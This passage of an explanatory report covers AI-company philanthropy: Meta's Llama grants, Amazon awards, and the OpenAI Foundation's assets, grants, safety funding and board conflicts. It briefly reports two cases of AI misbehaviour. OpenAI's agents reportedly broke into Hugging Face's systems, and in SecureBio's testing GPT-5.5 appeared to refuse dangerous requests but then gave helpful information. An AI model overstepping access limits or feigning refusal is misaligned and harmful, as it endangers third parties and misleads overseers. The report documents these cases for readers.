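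Meta ran the accelerator with government departments in all four countries, put policymakers on the juries, and expected the work to influence "emerging AI policies". Meta wants governments to favor downloadable models, so this contact with officials may be worth more to it than any of the products the startups build.

### Meta's grants after Llama

The Llama grants seem to have ended. Meta's *Unlocking economic impact through open source AI* lists the programs, and its latest dated entries are from 2025. The last grants under the Llama name may have been that year's awards for African startups and researchers, which were worth $20,000 each according to Bizcommunity's *SA AI startups win Meta, Data Science Africa’s Llama Impact Grant*.

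Meta still makes similar grants under other names. In July 2026, Meta's *Announcing the AI Glasses Impact Grant Recipients* (2026) named 30 US organizations that use its AI glasses, in a program worth nearly $2 million. In October, Meta announced $2 million for researchers at five US universities who use its models, along with access to the latest ones. In November, it announced a $700,000 grant program for startups and developers in seven countries (Whitehead, 2026, *Meta Announces $700,000 AI Grant and Learning Hub Covering Four African Countries*). These grants total about $4.7 million, more than both main rounds of Llama grants combined.

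That year, Meta twice changed its policy on releasing models. In April it launched Muse Spark, its first model without downloadable weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Former grantees could keep using their copies of Llama but couldn't download its successor. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. Meta released them on October 15 as Muse Spark Open.

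The new model, Muse Spark Open, is a poor replacement for some Llama projects. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters. Running it at home takes two top-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. AiSee, a wearable device for people with impaired vision that won an Innovation Award, uses a Llama model about a hundredth of that size, with 8 billion parameters, for the part that runs on mobile devices. Solo Tech, a second-round winner, uses Llama offline in rural areas with poor internet access, so renting the larger model from a hosting company wouldn't help it much. The license may also be a problem for some companies, because its "limited commercial terms" make the model free for "many developers", but not all.

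### Leaving a model or leaving a cloud

A downloaded model usually ties a charity to its donor less than a cloud account does. A charity on AWS has to keep paying or its system stops, while a Llama grantee can run its copy on its own machines or with any hosting company, and the model keeps working even if Meta stops supporting it. The main drawback of keeping the same model is that it gradually falls behind newer ones.

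Replacing a model still takes work. Developers have to rewrite their instructions to the model and test everything again. If they fine-tuned the old model (trained it further on their own data), they also have to fine-tune the new one. Digital Green planned to fine-tune Llama on agricultural data for its farming chatbot. It could reuse the data with another company's model, but would need to check the new answers in Hindi, Swahili and Kikuyu. For a medical product, testing could be the largest expense. Doses AI, a British company that won a second-round grant, uses Llama to process prescriptions for a pharmacy robot. It might well find changing clouds easier than changing models.

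A project can also depend on both companies, since a downloaded model still needs a computer to run on. Amazon's *AWS and Meta team up to accelerate AI innovation* announced a joint program that required US startups to build on Llama and join AWS Activate, Amazon's hub for startups. Under another program, Meta reimbursed startups for up to $6,000 a month in cloud costs for six months, while they gave it feedback on Llama. After that, startups had to pay for the cloud themselves but could keep using Llama for free.

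Meta therefore benefits less directly than Amazon. It gets feedback, more developers who know its models, and examples to use in its campaign for open models. When Zuckerberg promised the new release in August, he argued that a few companies shouldn't control powerful AI and urged Washington to support American efforts. A farming chatbot in Kenya is good evidence that open models can be useful, but it does little to show whether releasing the most powerful ones is safe.

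### Support for AI safety research

Amazon supports some related research through the Amazon Research Awards, which give academics unrestricted funds and AWS credits. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) reported 68 recipients at 49 universities in 11 countries. The topics included AI agents, AI for information security, and automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to check that software behaves as intended. Some of these projects may be AI safety research, but others may use AI to protect ordinary computer systems. Amazon more clearly supports safety research through its 2026 AWS Fellows, 12 doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, which works on safe and trustworthy AI.

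Meta's closest program is a 2024 scheme, described in its *LLM Evaluation Research Grant Terms and Conditions*, that funded research on evaluating language models. Such research can include testing models for dangerous behavior but often only measures how capable they are. One of the Innovation Awards, worth at most $35,000 in cash, also went to a safety project. AIM Intelligence is adapting Llama to improve safety measures for the Korean language, including for hate speech.

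These examples are too few to estimate what either company spends on safety research, and none is clearly about AI governance. They also exclude any contributions to joint safety funds with other developers.

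## The OpenAI Foundation and the joint funds for AI safety research

The Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta programs belong to the companies that fund them, while at OpenAI a nonprofit formally controls the company. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business under the nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

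The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring. Microsoft owned slightly more, about 27%, but it can't appoint the board.

### $167 billion on paper

In December 2026 The New York Times reported on the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. That makes it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

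Very little of this is money the Foundation can spend. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) pointed out that the Foundation can't easily sell its OpenAI shares because they don't trade on a stock exchange, which limits how fast it can give. The rights aren't shares yet. To pay for large grants, the Foundation has to sell some of its stake, borrow against it or get cash from somewhere else. The $167 billion also depends on what investors think OpenAI is worth, and a large sale could push the price down. Going public would make selling easier. OpenAI filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, but said then that it hadn't decided when it would list.

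If 26% of OpenAI was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth about $540 billion and Microsoft's 27% stake about $146 billion. That stake is more than 36 times the size of Microsoft's five-year Elevate pledge. Microsoft therefore stands to gain much more financially from OpenAI's success than from its own philanthropy.

### From $7.6 million to $1 billion

The nonprofit gave away little for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its work into the business, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists $7.6 million in grants. In 2025 the total rose to about $41 million, nearly all of it in a single round of grants to community groups.

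In March 2026 the Foundation announced a much larger plan. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Part of this counts toward an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. That commitment has no timetable, and OpenAI declined to give one to The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Even if $1 billion a year went entirely to those two fields, meeting the commitment would take 25 years.

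The Foundation has reportedly approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. The most detailed source is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which also gives figures from the tax filing. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* has the same numbers, probably from the same original report, so it adds little confirmation. If the figures are right, the Foundation has met Taylor's target about three months early if "invest" means approve grants, but is still well short of it if "invest" means pay them out.

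The main sums it announced in 2026 were at different stages:

| Program | Amount | Stage when announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life sciences, mainly Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | first grants |
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | initial commitment |
| AI resilience | over $130 million | being finalized |
| People-First AI Fund, rest of first round | $9.5 million | recipients named |
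| Public Data for Health | over $125 million | first group of grants |
| People-First AI Fund, second round | $50 million | recipients named |

These add up to about $665 million, or two-thirds of the reported $1 billion. The rest may be later grants in the same programs or less publicized grants.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule requiring private foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year doesn't apply to it. Its $1 billion a year is about 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets. Under the 5% rule, it would have to spend roughly $8.4 billion a year and could complete its $25 billion commitment in three years.

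That percentage makes the Foundation look less generous than it is, because most of its wealth is hard to sell and it hired the heads of its main programs only in 2026. As of June it still had no executive director. Such a new organization would struggle to spend $8 billion a year well. In absolute terms, $1 billion is nearly six times Google.org's long-run annual average, excluding employee giving and the match. But the Foundation could still publish a schedule for the $25 billion, even with new staff and illiquid shares.

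### Community and health grants

The People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025, an average of about $195,000. Many were food banks, churches or after-school programs with little connection to technology. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes later grants to groups that already had plans for AI. One of them, Dollar For, helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven and hopes to use AI to raise the total forgiven from $150 million to $1 billion.

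The second full round, announced in October 2026, was for community services, the arts and local journalism. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients sharing $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. JustFix is exploring AI tools to help New York renters understand rent records and eviction cases, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.

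These grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI products or none. Meta, by contrast, requires grantees to build on Llama, and Amazon prefers proposals that use its cloud. OpenAI may still benefit if more nonprofits start using AI, but it has to compete for them as customers.

Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, leads the Foundation's program to bring AI tools and training to nonprofits. That program could become more commercial. If the tools are mostly OpenAI's, it will resemble Google's and Microsoft's programs.

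The health grants have less to do with selling AI. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can share. They argue that some valuable datasets never get made because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One recipient, OpenADMET, will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drug molecules, and run competitions in which AI models predict unseen results. Such data should help drug developers whichever AI model they use.

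### Gifts from the company itself

OpenAI, the company, also makes grants, which are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. In September 2026, the company made its own $1 billion commitment, for cyberdefense. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes it as AI tools, training and technical help, first for organizations that run essential US services. The commitment appears to be largely in kind.

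In a smaller program, OpenAI chose 14 organizations to share $1 million in grants and offered each up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. If all 14 took the maximum, credits would total $14 million and cash would make up only 7% of the package. One of the 14, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is doing AI governance research on the legal and practical barriers to sharing information about AI-related biological threats across borders. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of the $1 million the group received.

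In October OpenAI also pledged $5 million toward a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians to review AI-produced research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). The $15 million includes "resources" as well as funding, so some of it may not be cash.

### AI resilience

The Foundation calls its work to prepare society for risks from advanced AI "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead it. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI to electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions until societies developed insulated wires, electrical codes and independent testing laboratories. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. He now considers alignment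 one part of a larger job that also requires outside research, public infrastructure and cooperation across the industry.

The program began with four areas:

- **Biology:** preventing and detecting engineered pandemics, and developing protective equipment, air cleaning and medical treatments.
- **Cybersecurity:** protecting important organizations that can't afford strong defenses of their own.
- **Model safety:** independent testing of AI models, public systems for checking that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research.
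- **Young people:** independent research on how AI affects children's development, learning and relationships.

Of the four areas, only model safety is mainly AI safety research. The other three aim to limit the damage when people misuse AI or are harmed by it. There are good reasons to fund both kinds of work. A well-aligned model from one company doesn't stop a criminal from using another company's model, while better pandemic detection helps whichever model the criminal used. But better detection can't keep a powerful AI system under human control.

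In the same June 2026 post, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. He didn't name the recipients or divide the sum among the four areas. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, close to the $35 million Google.org has committed to policy research through its Digital Futures Fund, but the actual share could be much higher or lower.

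One recipient, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, received $17.2 million for its detection program. Many existing systems look for known pathogens and might miss an engineered virus. SecureBio instead reads the genetic material of everything in a wastewater sample or nasal swab, then searches the results for signs of danger. It now takes 14 days to get from collecting a sample to a usable result, and SecureBio aims to use the grant to reduce that to three days within a year.

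If infections doubled every four days, a system that was 11 days faster would find an outbreak at about a seventh of the size. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computing, with little new science. The lab has the capacity to process more samples but couldn't afford the supplies, so the grant will also pay for those, along with nasal swabs in three more cities. A system large enough to protect a whole country would cost significantly more.

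SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The grant raises a question about the independence of this testing, since a harsh report on an OpenAI model could conceivably put a future grant at risk. To reduce this danger, SecureBio keeps its detection and AI teams under separate leaders and budgets. The grant can pay only for detection and does not limit what any part of SecureBio can publish.

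There is some evidence that the separation works. While the grant was pending, SecureBio's AI team published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that reported serious weaknesses in the model's safeguards. In some tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then gave information that would help with it. One critical report can't rule out that SecureBio will gradually become less critical, and OpenAI paid for the assessment, which is normal for such work. An independent testing body would be in a stronger position if it could operate without money from any AI company or its affiliates.

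### Two funds shared with other companies

Joint funds partly solve this problem because the donors don't deal with researchers directly. The two main ones OpenAI supports are the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Forum disclosed only the combined sum, so each company's share is unknown. Even if the philanthropists had contributed nothing, the four companies would have averaged only about $2.5 million each. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later and were not among the fund's original backers.

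According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers and regulators can use to judge whether an AI model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, which also worked on the test, has thus received support from the OpenAI Foundation, from OpenAI as a customer and from a fund that OpenAI helped start. Few groups have the expertise for this kind of testing, and the companies whose models they test are among the most willing to pay for it.

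The Alignment Project is larger and focuses more on technical safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created it to fund independent alignment work around the world. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's new total of more than £27 million. The money came from the company, so it shouldn't count as part of the Foundation's AI resilience program.

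OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts typical awards at £50,000 to £1 million, with optional access to computing. Topics include game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. OpenAI argues that its own researchers are best placed to study problems that require access to its latest models, while outsiders can try theories that no company has on its agenda. It also says its grant doesn't influence which projects the Institute selects, a claim that is more credible because the grant pays for projects that experts had already reviewed.

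Vox names Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon among the other companies involved. OpenAI is contributing a cash grant, while Amazon has offered cloud credits. Microsoft and Anthropic don't seem to have published the size of their contributions, so the companies can't be ranked by cash. Neither OpenAI nor Vox names Google or Meta as a backer.

OpenAI's $7.5 million is the largest confirmed contribution by a single company to either fund. That is little for OpenAI, but the Alignment Project's £27 million is a lot for a field in which a single award can be £50,000. If the Foundation gave model safety a quarter of its first $130 million, it would nearly match the project's total.

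### The conflict of interest

The Foundation is supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone, but it gets richer when OpenAI's value rises. A 1% fall in the value of its equity would cost it about $1.4 billion, more than the minimum it expected to give in a year. The Foundation could easily lose more than that if it forced OpenAI to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

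The Foundation and the company also share most of their directors, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In June 2026, Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September but not the company's, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both.

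An agreement with California's attorney general required the second appointment within a year of the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics in October 2026, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but argues that the company ignored its intent. The critics think directors can't reliably put the charity's mission first while also pursuing higher valuations for investors. They also note that Christiano's appointment came shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and suspect that publicity was part of the reason for it.

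Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits and other groups, also objects to the overlap. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compares the restructuring to the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers into businesses in the 1990s. Those deals put the charitable assets into new foundations with boards separate from the companies, and she thinks OpenAI should have followed the same principle. The coalition has called for the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI valuations fall.

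OpenAI damaged relations further when it sent subpoenas to several nonprofit critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder. It was looking for ties to Musk, but some recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's nonprofit advisory commission, called them "distressing."

Taylor's main reply is that the structure uses commercial success to fund charity, because the Foundation's stake grows with the company. He also argues that it keeps "mission-focused governance" at the center. The company's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, provides a formal check and can require changes or delays before OpenAI releases a model. The Foundation has also shown some tolerance for critics in its grants. PICO California, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 with no special limits on advocacy and planned to stay in the coalition.

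Taylor's first argument covers where the money will come from, but not what happens when safety and OpenAI's value conflict. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark also controls a large business and funds research from its stake, but critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent. The OpenAI Foundation could make its own board more independent by appointing more directors from outside the company. Selling shares gradually would also help by providing cash for grants and making the Foundation less dependent on OpenAI's share price, though it would give up some of the gains if the company kept growing.
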